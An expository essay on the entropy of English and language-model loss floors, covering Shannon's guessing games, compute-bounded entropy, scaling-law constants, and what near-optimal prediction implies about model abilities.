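Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents: 500 pages of 1,000 coin flips, 299 pages with the first 1,000 digits of pi, 200 lines that each give a 2,048-bit product of two primes and then the smaller prime, and one million-bit string generated from a 128-bit seed. Each product adds about 2,000 bits to a predictor's total loss under every definition, because somebody chose the primes at random.

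The table adds a much weaker predictor that can only count how often each symbol appears. It neither stores nor computes pi, and it can't use Coppersmith's method.

| Documents | Loss with unlimited computing (bits) | Loss within the budget (bits) | Loss if counting symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pages of coin flips | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 299 pages of pi | 0 | 0 | 993,000 |
| 200 products with a factor | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
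| 1 seeded string | 128 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total, rounded | 900,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,100,000 |

The column for unlimited computing applies to both the Bayes-optimal predictor and the best computable one. Learning which kind of document comes next adds about 1.5 bits per document to the loss of every predictor that knows the proportions, or 1,500 bits overall, too little to affect the rounded totals. In general, a predictor that must divide its budget among several kinds of text can have a higher loss than the sum of the separate floors. Here, one program within the budget can easily hold both the digits of pi and Coppersmith's method, so the floors can be added.

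Of the two million bits that are irreducible within the budget, about 1.1 million are due to the limit on computation, and the seeded string accounts for a million of those. Without that string, the floor would be about 900,000 bits with unlimited computation and 1,000,000 within the budget, so the choice of definition would hardly matter.

If someone replaces the seeded string with a million real coin flips, the floor for unlimited computing rises from 900,000 to 1.9 million bits, because the new string has a million bits of entropy instead of 128. The floor within the budget stays at two million. If the generator is good, no feasible test can detect the replacement, so someone who trained a model on this corpus and saw its loss settle near two million bits could not tell from the text whether a million of those bits came from coin flips or from the generator.

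## What measurements of the entropy of text show

Researchers estimate the entropy of real text by having people or programs predict it, because nobody knows which sources produced the text or how much randomness each one contributed. Their estimates for English have fallen from about 1.3 bits per character in 1951 to under 0.9. These estimates are upper bounds and don't show how much lower the entropy of English could be.

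### Guessing games and bets

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon started from tables of letter frequencies. A predictor that gives each of 27 characters (26 letters and a space) the same probability has a loss of log₂ 27, or 4.76, bits per character. Using the frequency of each character lowers the loss to 4.03 bits, also using the previous character lowers it to 3.32, and using the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. Nobody had tables for longer strings, so Shannon used a person as the predictor instead, since anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without counting.

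Shannon had a subject read part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guess the next character until they got it right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100 and the second 7 times. Shannon then imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses. Given only the number of guesses at each position, the twin could rebuild the passage, so the numbers contain all the information in the text. The frequencies of those numbers therefore give an upper bound on the text's entropy per character, which was 1.3 bits with 100 letters of context.

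Shannon also calculated a lower bound of 0.6 bits. This is the entropy of the least random text consistent with the guesses, in which some characters are equally likely at each point and the rest are impossible. He proved this bound only for an ideal guesser, but rough calculations convinced him that it held for his subject too. Both bounds come from just 100 predictions. Matt Mahoney recalculated them from the raw counts and got 0.65 and 1.24. Simple smoothing of the counts changed them to 0.68 and 1.43.

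The number of guesses shows how a subject ranks the characters but not how much likelier one is than the next. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore asked subjects to bet. At each position, the subject divides all their capital among the 27 characters, and the money on the right one pays 27 for 1. Someone who put a fraction *b* on the right character now has 27*b* times as much money. The logarithm of the final capital therefore gives the subject's total log loss. If *Sₙ* is the capital after *n* characters, starting from 1, the average loss is

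$$\log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

A subject who loses 1.3 bits per character multiplies their capital by about 11 with each character.

In one of these experiments, 12 people bet on text from the same Jefferson biography, and their individual losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Debowski (2018) gives 1.25 bits for the 12 betting as a committee. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, also give 1.25 as Cover and King's upper bound.

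Shannon's only subject was apparently his wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019). They repeated his game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. (They also tried the betting version, but most people gave up partway through.) Their lowest upper bound was 1.41 bits per character, with about 70 characters of context. By fitting a curve and extending it to unlimited context, they estimated 1.22 bits. They found that a reliable figure may need about 1,000 predictions at each context length. Smaller samples tend to give figures that are too low because they miss many of the rare cases where a person needs a dozen guesses.

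### Why every measured loss is an upper bound

Let *V* be the set of predictors within some compute budget, and let *q* be a trained model in that set. If *X* is the next token and *h* the prefix, then

$$H(X\mid h)\;\le\;H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid h)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[-\log q(X\mid h)\big]$$

Both inequalities follow from the earlier rule that a smaller class of predictors never has a lower loss floor, because the class containing only *q* is a subset of *V*. A measured loss is an average over a sample of text, so it can be slightly above or below the expected loss on the right-hand side, but a larger sample reduces this error.

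If a text has an entropy of 0.5 bits per character, the best predictor within the budget has a loss of 0.6, and the trained model has a loss of 0.8, then the experiment measures only the 0.8. It doesn't show how much of that loss comes from the entropy of the text, how much from the budget and how much from imperfect training. The same reasoning applies when people make the predictions.

Better predictors have therefore kept lowering the estimate. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) collects several of these figures. A 1992 model that used the previous two words to predict the next one gave 1.75 bits per character, worse than Shannon's subject. In the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, the best entry as of January 2024 gave about 0.90 bits. In a similar contest that doesn't limit size or running time, a small transformer reached 0.86, about half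 the 1992 figure, though the entropy of English itself presumably didn't fall that much.

### Loss at contexts of 10,000 characters

Language models can keep up a guessing game over many pages, which people can't do. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports the log loss of four models at each position in long English texts. Three were released models with between one and eight billion parameters, and the fourth was a smaller model trained for the paper on at least 100 times less data. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss at 100 characters of context was within Shannon's bounds. It then kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

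According to Scheibner and colleagues, Shannon took his own results to suggest a plateau at around 100 characters. But he had no measurements beyond that length, and he wrote that English might be even more predictable when structure across paragraphs and chapters is taken into account.

The average loss falls for two reasons, which contribute about equally. The loss on typical tokens gradually declines, and a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain, as would happen when a document repeats names and phrases. Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart still carry a small amount of information about each other.

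Language models' loss keeps falling as they see longer contexts, and some researchers conclude from this that text depends directly on what came thousands of characters earlier. This conclusion assumes that the models are close to ideal. Suppose a document gives two prime numbers on its first page and only their product on its last, followed by a question about the primes. A model that can see the first page answers easily, and one that can't has to factor the product. An ideal predictor can do the factoring, so it needs only the last page. A limited predictor's loss can therefore keep falling with longer contexts even if the true conditional entropy has stopped falling.

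Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the entropy of its own predictions, which is the loss the model would have if its probabilities were right. At long contexts, the two values were nearly equal for three of the four models. A perfect predictor's values must agree, but agreement is only weak evidence that a predictor is perfect. In the earlier cup example, the uniform guess has an entropy and a loss of 1.585 bits, although the best possible loss is 1.5 bits. A gap does show that a model's probabilities are wrong. The entropy of Qwen3's predictions was lower than its loss, so it was overconfident.

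### Extending the curves

In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per character falls in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. The entropy per character would then approach zero, and almost every character in a long enough text would be predictable. If the entropy is 1.3 bits per character at a context of 100 characters, his rule gives 0.13 bits at 10,000.

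*Logarithmic-time Schedules* treats this conjecture as too strong. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a relaxed version in which the average cost per symbol approaches a positive constant *h*:

$$r(n)=h+A\,n^{\beta-1}$$

Here *n* is the length of the text, *A* is a constant, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the number of bits per character falls. At 10,000 characters, the models' losses are several times higher than 0.13 bits, so they fit the relaxed version better. But an upper bound of 0.7 bits is consistent with a true entropy of 0.13 bits, or zero.

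*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) explains the shape of the curves with a theory of random grammars. In this theory, each document has its own version of a grammar, in which every rule is switched on or off, and a reader learns a rule's setting when the document uses it. As a document gets longer, it uses new rules less often, so each further token reveals less about the grammar and the loss falls more slowly. De Giuli read points off Scheibner and colleagues' graphs, fitted the theory to those points and calculated the loss that each curve approaches with unlimited context.

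| Model | Text | Limit (nats per token) | Characters per token | Limit (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | C4 web pages | 2.40 | 4.79 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | C4 web pages | 2.35 | 4.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | C4 web pages | 2.48 | 4.72 | 0.76 |
| DCLM 1.7B | C4 web pages | 2.70 | 4.65 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Poetry | 3.28 | 3.93 | 1.20 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Wikipedia | 2.20 | 4.61 | 0.69 |

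The last column can be calculated from the two before it. De Giuli's own table has the same values but lists those for Llama, Qwen and DCLM in a different order, which looks like a slip.

The four models' limits range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits on the same kind of web text, so the limit depends on more than the text. DCLM, which Scheibner and colleagues trained on much less data, has the highest limit. Even the lower limits may be too high, because the measured losses of Llama and Qwen were still falling where the fitted curves had nearly flattened. De Giuli also found that the theory fits equally well if each rule reveals a twentieth as much information and the grammar is much larger. A good fit doesn't establish how many rules there are or how much each one reveals.

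Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, try to explain the entropy of text by how texts divide into parts. They had a language model split each of 925 short stories from Reddit into at most four coherent chunks, split each chunk again, and so on down to single tokens. The chunk sizes resembled those from a process that places the divisions at random. That process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to Llama-3.3-70B's loss of 2.56 on the stories.

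The match is striking but hard to trust. If a text determines its own tree of chunks, the text's entropy is the tree's entropy plus the uncertainty that remains about the words once the tree is known. A tree entropy of 2.5 nats per token would leave at most 0.06 nats per token for the choice of words. That seems too little, because the tree records only the sizes of the chunks, so real trees are probably much less random than the theory assumes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't model word choice or syntax, and that the trees reflect the model that made them as well as the stories.

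### Why no sample can certify a lower bound

Consider a feasible test that uses a sample of text to certify that its source has at least half a bit of entropy per character. If good pseudorandom generators exist, any useful test of this kind will also certify some sources that have almost no entropy. To be useful, the test has to certify a million coin flips. It will then also certify a million bits from a good generator with a 128-bit seed, because otherwise it would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which no feasible test can do. But that output has only about 0.0001 bits of entropy per bit, so the test could measure only pseudoentropy.

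Unlimited computing power would reveal the generator but would not solve the problem, because any single sample is consistent with a source that was certain to produce it.

Shannon's lower bound fails in the same way if the guesser is limited. Someone who doesn't recognise the digits of pi will need each number of guesses from one to ten about equally often. Shannon's formula then gives a lower bound of 3.32 bits per digit for a sequence with no entropy. Liu uses a similar example, the digits of pi starting a hundred places after the decimal point, and compares the problem to showing that a program will never stop. Failing to compress a text doesn't prove that it can't be compressed.

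Liu suggests that researchers might establish lower bounds on the entropy of text by extracting random-looking bits from a large corpus and checking that they pass tests for pseudorandomness. But the output of a good pseudorandom generator would also pass those tests.

Assumptions about the source can make a lower bound possible. If each character depended only on the previous five, a large enough corpus would reveal all the probabilities, and we could calculate the entropy from them. Scheibner and colleagues' results suggest that English has no such short limit. None of this is evidence that the entropy of English is low. Strings from a generator are rare in ordinary prose, and people may well write with a good deal of real randomness. But we believe that because of what we know about people, and the measured losses don't establish it.

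### The constant in scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language that had no constant term. If extended far enough, these formulas would approach zero loss, although the researchers expected the trend to level off before then. Later that year, in work on images, video and other data, Tom Henighan and colleagues added a constant called the irreducible loss, which they interpreted as an estimate of the entropy of the data.

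The best-known version for text comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data,

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. The formula includes a constant, *E*, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Fitting it to more than 400 models, with up to about 16 billion parameters, gave *E* = 1.69 nats per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which 1.69 is the constant, about 0.08 comes from limited size and about 0.16 from limited data. The constant is nearly nine tenths of the predicted loss, and no trained model has reached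 it.

The value of *E* depends on the fit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the DeepMind paper's graphs and refitted the formula. They got a constant of about 1.82 nats and found that the original values fitted the reconstructed data poorly. Their constant differs from the original by 0.13 nats, which is more than limited model size contributes to the loss in the example.

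De Giuli's limits come from extrapolating a fixed model to longer contexts, while the scaling-law constant *E* comes from extrapolating to larger models and more data at a fixed context length. Neither extrapolation removes every constraint on a real model.

### Does the constant measure text or the model?

The question matters to a forecasting method that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023. The method asks how long a text a model can write before a judge can tell that a human didn't write it. In Liu's account, an ideal judge who wants odds of ten to one needs on average about

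$$T\approx\frac{\ln 10}{L-E}$$

tokens, where *L* is the model's loss. The smaller the excess loss, the longer the model can pass as human. The formula is right only if *E* is the true entropy of human text.

A commenter on Barnett's post about the method objected that the constant is not necessarily connected to the entropy of text. It is the loss that a particular architecture and training regime would approach on a particular kind of data, and a different architecture would have a different constant. The commenter added that loss varies between kinds of text, so a figure for web pages may not hold for scientific papers. They also doubted that loss indicates anything about human-level reasoning, since people predict tokens much worse than GPT models do.

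Barnett agreed with the description of the constant but didn't think the problem was fatal. He replied that entropy can be defined as the limit of the loss as models become more capable, so with a sufficiently broad family of models the constant should equal the entropy. He granted that nobody can be sure real models would converge to it, and that the limited context window is a reason to expect they wouldn't. He was using the DeepMind figures as the best available data, and better data could replace them. He also said that the method doesn't depend on how well people predict tokens, because it compares whole texts.

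Barnett is right about the ideal limit, because at a fixed context length a large enough network could store the full table of correct probabilities described earlier, and its loss would equal the conditional entropy given that much context. But the commenter is right about the number 1.69, which comes from a trend across models far smaller than that. Any loss that stays the same across those models becomes part of the constant, whatever its cause. For example, the roughly 500 bits of loss on the prime factor of a 2,048-bit product would look irreducible in any fit to feasible models.

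An error in the constant matters more to the forecast as models improve. Liu puts GPT-4's excess loss at about 0.14 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about 16 tokens to detect it. If the true entropy were 0.1 nats lower than the constant, the excess would be 0.24 and the judge would need about 10. Under the formula, a model whose loss equalled the constant would be perfect and could write forever without being detected. With the same 0.1-nat error, an ideal judge would need only about 23 tokens to detect it.

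### Memorised text, choice of corpus and units

A measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy of new text only if the predictor hasn't seen the test text before. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 bits per character on new text, but has memorised 5% of the test set and has zero loss there. Its measured loss is then 0.76 bits. The error of 0.04 bits is nearly as large as the difference between Llama's and Qwen's limits on web pages.

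Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles in their tests partly because the articles have dates, so a model can be tested on text published after its training. Their C4 results lack this safeguard, and they trained their own model on a filtered part of C4. They say it is unclear whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. Human subjects may also have access to the test text. Shannon chose passages that his subject didn't know, but Ren and colleagues couldn't stop people from looking up the sentences online. The Hutter Prize avoids this problem by counting the size of the program, including any network weights, so an entry gains nothing by storing the text in the program.

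The result also depends on the choice of text, so "the entropy of English" is an average over whichever texts are included. OLMo's limit is 1.20 bits per character on poetry and 0.69 on Wikipedia. Zhong and colleagues found the lowest losses on children's stories and the highest on modern poetry. The Hutter Prize file includes formatting code and timestamps, which are not English prose. Scheibner and colleagues used only C4 documents of at least 4,096 tokens for their main curves, so those curves describe long web pages. They also used an alphabet of 93 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, while Shannon used 27.

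Losses per token are even harder to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently. OLMo's limit on poetry is about 1.5 times its limit on Wikipedia per token, but about 1.75 times per character, because poetry has shorter tokens. Zhong and colleagues describe their 2.56 nats per token as consistent with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character, assuming that a token averages three to four characters. Their figure converts to 1.23 bits per character at three characters per token and 0.92 at four.

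The scaling-law constant has the same problem. Liu ran GPT-2's tokenizer on a set of Wikipedia articles, found an average of 4.5 characters per token, and used that to convert the constant from 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character. That is well below the value of about 0.8 that most other estimates suggest, and Liu suspects that the result depends heavily on how well the tokenizer suits the text. At 3.5 characters per token, the same constant would be 0.70 bits per character.

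## What a predictor that is close to perfect must be able to do

Every real predictor has some excess loss, so in practice the ideal matters only if a small excess still guarantees something about what a predictor can do. Suppose a predictor's average loss is 0.01 bits per token above the Bayes-optimal predictor's. That would be very good, since Liu estimates GPT-4's excess at 0.14 nats (about 0.2 bits), which is about 20 times larger.

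An average excess of 0.01 bits could come from small errors on every token. For example, if every token were a choice between two equally likely options, a predictor that always gave one of them 56% would have this excess. The same average could also come from an excess of 10 bits on one token in a thousand and none on the others. If the prefix determines that token, the predictor gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Such a predictor is perfect on 999 of every 1,000 tokens, but if the remaining tokens are the answers to the calculations in the text, it will get almost all of those answers wrong.

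The average does limit how common large errors are, because the excess loss after a prefix is never negative. At an average of 0.01 bits, the excess can be 1 bit or more after at most one prefix in 100, and 10 bits or more after at most one in 1,000. A predictor can therefore lack any ability that would save less than 0.01 bits per token on average, which is the number of bits saved when the ability helps multiplied by how often it helps. The figures in this table are invented for illustration, except the 500 bits, which come from the earlier estimate for a 2,048-bit product.

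| Ability | Bits saved each time | How often it helps | Cost of lacking it (bits per token) | Needed for an average excess of 0.01 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a name from earlier in the document | 5 | 1 token in 100 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Doing a sum | 10 | 1 token in 10,000 | 0.001 | No |
| Picking the murderer from eight suspects in a novel | 3 | once in 100,000 tokens | 0.00003 | No |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit product | 500 | once in a billion tokens | 0.0000005 | No |

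A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model wants to know whether it can name the country, but the training loss gives that token the same weight as "capital" after "the". The commenter concludes that tests built around what people care about underestimate models, because they have learned a great deal that no test covers. Equal weighting also means that a low loss can hide failures on the tokens people care about.

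Small excesses also add up, as in the cup example. An excess of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, which is a factor of about 1,000 in the probability of a typical text. By the formula in Barnett and Besiroglu's forecasting method, an ideal judge would need about 330 tokens to be ten to one sure that a human, not the predictor, wrote the text.

### How little memory a low average requires

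*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a bound that limits how much of the past a predictor needs for its average loss to be close to optimal. The bound depends on *I*, the mutual information between everything a source produces before a given moment and everything it produces after. A predictor that sees only the last *ℓ* tokens, and gives each next token its true probability given those tokens, has an average excess loss of at most *I*/*ℓ* compared with a Bayes-optimal predictor that sees the whole past. A window of *I*/*ε* tokens is therefore enough to come within *ε*. If *I* is 20 bits, a window of 2,000 tokens keeps the average excess to at most 0.01 bits.

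The proof relies on the fact that the predictor can't keep being surprised. If it does worse on a token than the predictor with the whole past, that token carries information about the part of the past outside the window. The token then enters the window, where it helps with later predictions. To make this exact, take any block of *ℓ* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ℓ, and call everything before it the past. By the chain rule for mutual information,

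$$I\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} I(\text{past};\,x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

When the predictor reaches *xₜ*, its window contains the block so far and some of the tokens before the block. It lacks only part of the past, so its excess loss on *xₜ* is at most the corresponding term in the sum. The *ℓ* excess losses therefore add up to at most *I*, and their average is at most *I*/*ℓ*.

The distance over which bits depend on each other does not determine how much information about the past a predictor needs. Consider a source that endlessly repeats a random sequence of a million bits. Each bit equals the bit a million places earlier, but the past and future share only about 20 bits of information, enough to specify a position in the sequence. A predictor that has stored the sequence can nearly always identify the current position from the last 30 bits.

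The theorem requires *I* to be limited, but for human text *I* may keep growing as the text gets longer. Under the relaxed version of Hilberg's conjecture, a text of *n* characters takes an average of *h* + *An*^(*β*−1) bits per character, and its two halves share *An*^*β*(2^(1−*β*) − 1) bits. If, for example, *β* = 0.5, *A* = 5 and *h* = 0.7, the average is 1.2 bits per character at 100 characters and approaches 0.7 for longer texts. The halves of a million-character text then share about 2,100 bits, and the theorem gives a window of about 210,000 characters for an average excess of 0.01 bits per character. This window covers a fifth of the text, so it is not a short memory.

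The theorem also assumes that the predictor has the true probabilities for every window. Estimating them by counting takes on the order of *d*^(*ℓ*+1) sequences, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens and a window of 2,000, that is about 10⁸⁹⁵⁹ sequences, far more than a corpus of 10¹³ tokens could contain. Sharan and colleagues prove that cleverer methods can't always avoid needing so much data. Their proof concerns sources that move among *n* hidden states and produce a token at each step. In principle, learning to predict such a source takes only about *n*² + *nd* tokens. But for some of these sources, any method whose running time is polynomial in *d* needs an amount of data exponential in (log *n*)/*ε*, provided that certain random logic puzzles are as hard as researchers believe.

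Sharan and colleagues regard their theorem as good news for tasks such as financial forecasting, where the goal is a low average error. For language, they call it "a kind of negative result", because a predictor can have a low average loss while ignoring how distant parts of a text fit together. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film written by a neural network. Most of its sentences make sense individually, but it has no overall plot. They suggest scoring predictors only on selected tokens, or giving more weight to uncommon ones, though they suspect similar theorems may hold for those scores too.

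A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a predictor follows a long argument or plot. But a real network with a low loss must have found rules for predicting text that are much more compact than a table with 10⁸⁹⁵⁹ entries, because no such table can exist. A short window can also contain a whole hard problem. For example, a product and its prime factors fit easily into 2,000 tokens, so the true probabilities for that window depend on the factors. Under the theorem, a predictor does not need long memory, but it may still need a lot of computation.

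### Continuations that a limited judge accepts

Cao and Vempala get a stronger conclusion from low loss by examining the text a model writes. In their setup, a program called the judge reads a genuine prefix and the next *k* tokens, which are either the real continuation or one written by the model. The judge then flags or accepts the continuation. Its advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than real ones, averaged over all positions in the documents. The advantage is 0 if the judge can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can.

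Cao and Vempala show that if a model's excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor is *δ* nats per token, no judge has an advantage above √(*kδ*/2), even with unlimited computing power. The table gives this limit for three levels of excess loss, converted from bits.

| Tokens the judge reads after the prefix | Excess of 0.2 bits per token | Excess of 0.01 bits | Excess of 0.0001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
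| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 100 | no guarantee | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.19 |

If a judge sees equal numbers of real and model continuations, an advantage of 0.06 means it can be right 53% of the time. At GPT-4's estimated excess of about 0.2 bits per token, the formula guarantees nothing for continuations longer than 14 tokens.

Their main theorem limits the judge instead of requiring a small excess. It covers recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory. It compares the network with the lowest expected loss at a given size to the one with the lowest expected loss at a slightly larger size. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than *ε*²/4*k* nats per token, then no judge that is itself a recurrent network within a stated size and running time has an advantage above *ε* against the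 smaller network. Otherwise, the comparison is repeated starting from the larger size. If the first size is picked at random from a wide enough range, two networks are enough at least 90% of the time.

The proof uses a successful judge to improve the model. If a judge has an advantage of *α*, a new network can run it on every possible continuation of *k* tokens, multiply the model's probability for each flagged continuation by e^(−*α*), and rescale. This lowers the loss by at least *α*²/4*k* nats per token. The new network is only slightly larger than the old one, because it adds just the judge and some working memory. The argument doesn't require training to find the judge. If no slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss, then no such judge exists.

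The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest expected loss. Real training adjusts a network step by step on a finite corpus and may not find it. Cao and Vempala leave how much data is needed to later work. The network's size must grow roughly as *k*²/*ε*⁴ times the judge's size, regardless of document length. The allowed running time is the larger obstacle, because the improved network has to go through all possible continuations. For an alphabet of two symbols, the bound is the judge's running time multiplied by (*k*2ᵏ) to a power proportional to *k*/*ε*². With *k* = 10, *ε* = 0.1 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, that factor is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰. Cao and Vempala think long running times are unavoidable for some texts, since a small judge can check prime factors by multiplying them.

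They illustrate the theorem with a corpus of mathematical derivations that a small network can check. Minimising the loss then yields a model that writes derivations of up to *k* tokens and is correct about as often as the corpus. The guarantee is weaker for a mixed corpus because it averages over all the text. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, only 10 of every 1,000 windows of 10 tokens contain an answer. A model that gets every answer wrong therefore gives the judge an advantage of at most 0.01 from those errors, so the theorem with *ε* = 0.1 doesn't rule out such a model.

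A predictor can be poor by the Bayes-optimal standard even if no feasible judge can flag its continuations. On the earlier million-bit seeded string, a model that writes coin flips has an excess loss of nearly a million bits, but feasible judges have no usable advantage in telling its output from the real string. A predictor can also be the best possible within its budget and still be easy to catch. For example, it can't factor a large product, so a judge that multiplies the factors it writes will flag nearly every pair.

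Yudkowsky makes a related comparison between predicting text and fooling a judge, using a text that gives a hash and then the message it was computed from. A hash is a code that anyone can compute from a message but nobody can feasibly reverse. To fool a judge, a writer can choose a message and compute its hash, while a predictor that reads the hash first has to reverse it. This shortcut doesn't work with Cao and Vempala's judge, because the model has to continue a genuine prefix that may end with the hash. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that continuing a given text convincingly is even harder than predicting it. A predictor that can't reverse the hash can spread its probability over many messages and limit its loss, but a writer must choose one.

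### Prefixes outside the training distribution

Average loss measures predictions only on prefixes that the source produces. When a model writes at length, the prefix increasingly consists of its own output, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee good predictions after such prefixes. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives the example of a model writing chess commentary. The model writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, a mistake that chess books don't make. It then continues as if the statement were true, and its later moves stop making sense. The predictor that loses 10 bits on one token in a thousand would make about one such error per thousand tokens of its own writing. Another commenter replies that people make similar slips and go back to fix them, and that a model can do the same if it writes more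 text. Average loss doesn't show whether a model does this, because that depends on its behaviour after unusual prefixes.

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which an opponent chooses the next token to make the predictor fail. A player in a repeated game uses a predictor of the opponent's moves and always plays the best reply to its prediction. If the moves come from a distribution that the predictor has learned perfectly, the player does at least as well on average as with any single fixed move. But an opponent who knows the predictor can work out the player's next move and choose a move against it, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. In rock-paper-scissors, this lets the opponent win every round.

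The player can make this harder by choosing replies partly at random, but with some predictors it still does badly. Mohri and colleagues show that for every predictor with unlimited context, there is another that gives almost exactly the same probabilities to whole sequences and avoids the problem. A player that uses this second predictor with partly random replies does nearly as well per round, over a long game, as the best fixed move, whatever the opponent does. So two predictors can be almost identical on text from the source but perform very differently against an opponent. With a limited context window, some distributions have no such counterpart.

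### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano uses a different version of the game to argue that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals little about a predictor that is far from perfect. The player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win 33% of the time by choosing at random, without any ability to break the encryption.

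The encryption has to add random padding to each move. Otherwise the player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the public key and see which result matches. With padding, no feasible player can do noticeably better than chance if RSA is as hard to break as cryptographers believe. If the opponent chooses moves at random, such a player has a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, per move. All of that is excess loss relative to a predictor with unlimited computing, but almost none of it is excess relative to the budget-optimal predictor. The failure could also be hard to notice in a larger corpus. If encrypted moves made up one token in 160, a predictor that was perfect on everything else would have an average excess loss of about 0.01 bits per token relative to the predictor with unlimited computing.

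Christiano made the comparison in reply to a reader who asked why a task's difficulty should matter less when a model is far from the best possible score. He had already agreed that perfect loss on GPT-4's task would be much harder to achieve than being human, but he objected that a predictor can keep improving almost indefinitely, so the difficulty of the endpoint doesn't describe the model at any earlier stage. The loss the model achieves is more informative. If a player's average loss over 10,000 encrypted moves were 1.5 bits, it would save about 850 bits compared with guessing. By the earlier argument about lucky predictors, the probability of saving that much by chance is at most about 2⁻⁸⁵⁰, so the player must have learned something about the moves, though its play would still be far from perfect.

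## Which definition the argument for superhuman intelligence needs

People use the difficulty of perfect prediction to support two conclusions about real systems. The incentive claim is that next-token prediction keeps rewarding ability above the human level. The forecast is that systems trained on next-token prediction will become superhuman. The incentive claim can be true even if the forecast is false, because a system can fall short of what its training rewards.

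In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky says he was making the incentive claim. He explains that he was answering the argument that AIs won't acquire abilities humans lack, because developers only train them to imitate human text and so they have no use for such abilities. He restates his position as "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". The argument he was answering is common. Another commenter had heard it from skilled Google engineers, who changed their minds when they considered a text that gives a hash and then the message that produced it.

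### What the incentive claim assumes

The incentive claim rests on three premises.

1. The training text contains passages that no person could predict well from what comes before them.
2. Engineers could build a predictor that predicts some of those passages better than any person could.
3. A better prediction lowers the training loss, no matter who wrote the passage or how easily they wrote it.

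If all three premises are true, a human-level predictor could still lower its loss by gaining an ability that people lack. The premise about training loss follows from the definition of log loss, so only the other two need evidence.

People often copy things down from instruments, computers and the world around them, so the argument that Yudkowsky rejects is wrong to assume that everything in a text came out of its author's head. The web is full of timestamps, server logs, measurements and program output. It also has many games between chess engines such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any human. Whoever posted those games may have been a beginner, but a predictor needs to be very strong at chess to predict the moves well.

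A feasible predictor could contain a chess engine, because Stockfish is small enough to run on a phone. It wouldn't be certain of every move, since an engine's choices depend on its version and thinking time. But if it lost 0.5 bits per move and the best human guesser lost 1.5, it would beat that human by 80 bits over a game of 80 moves.

None of this involves a perfect predictor. Let *L*ₕᵤₘₐₙ be the lowest average loss that any person could reach, and let *V* again be the set of predictors within a compute budget. For that budget, the incentive claim needs only

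$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid h)\;<\;L_{\text{human}}$$

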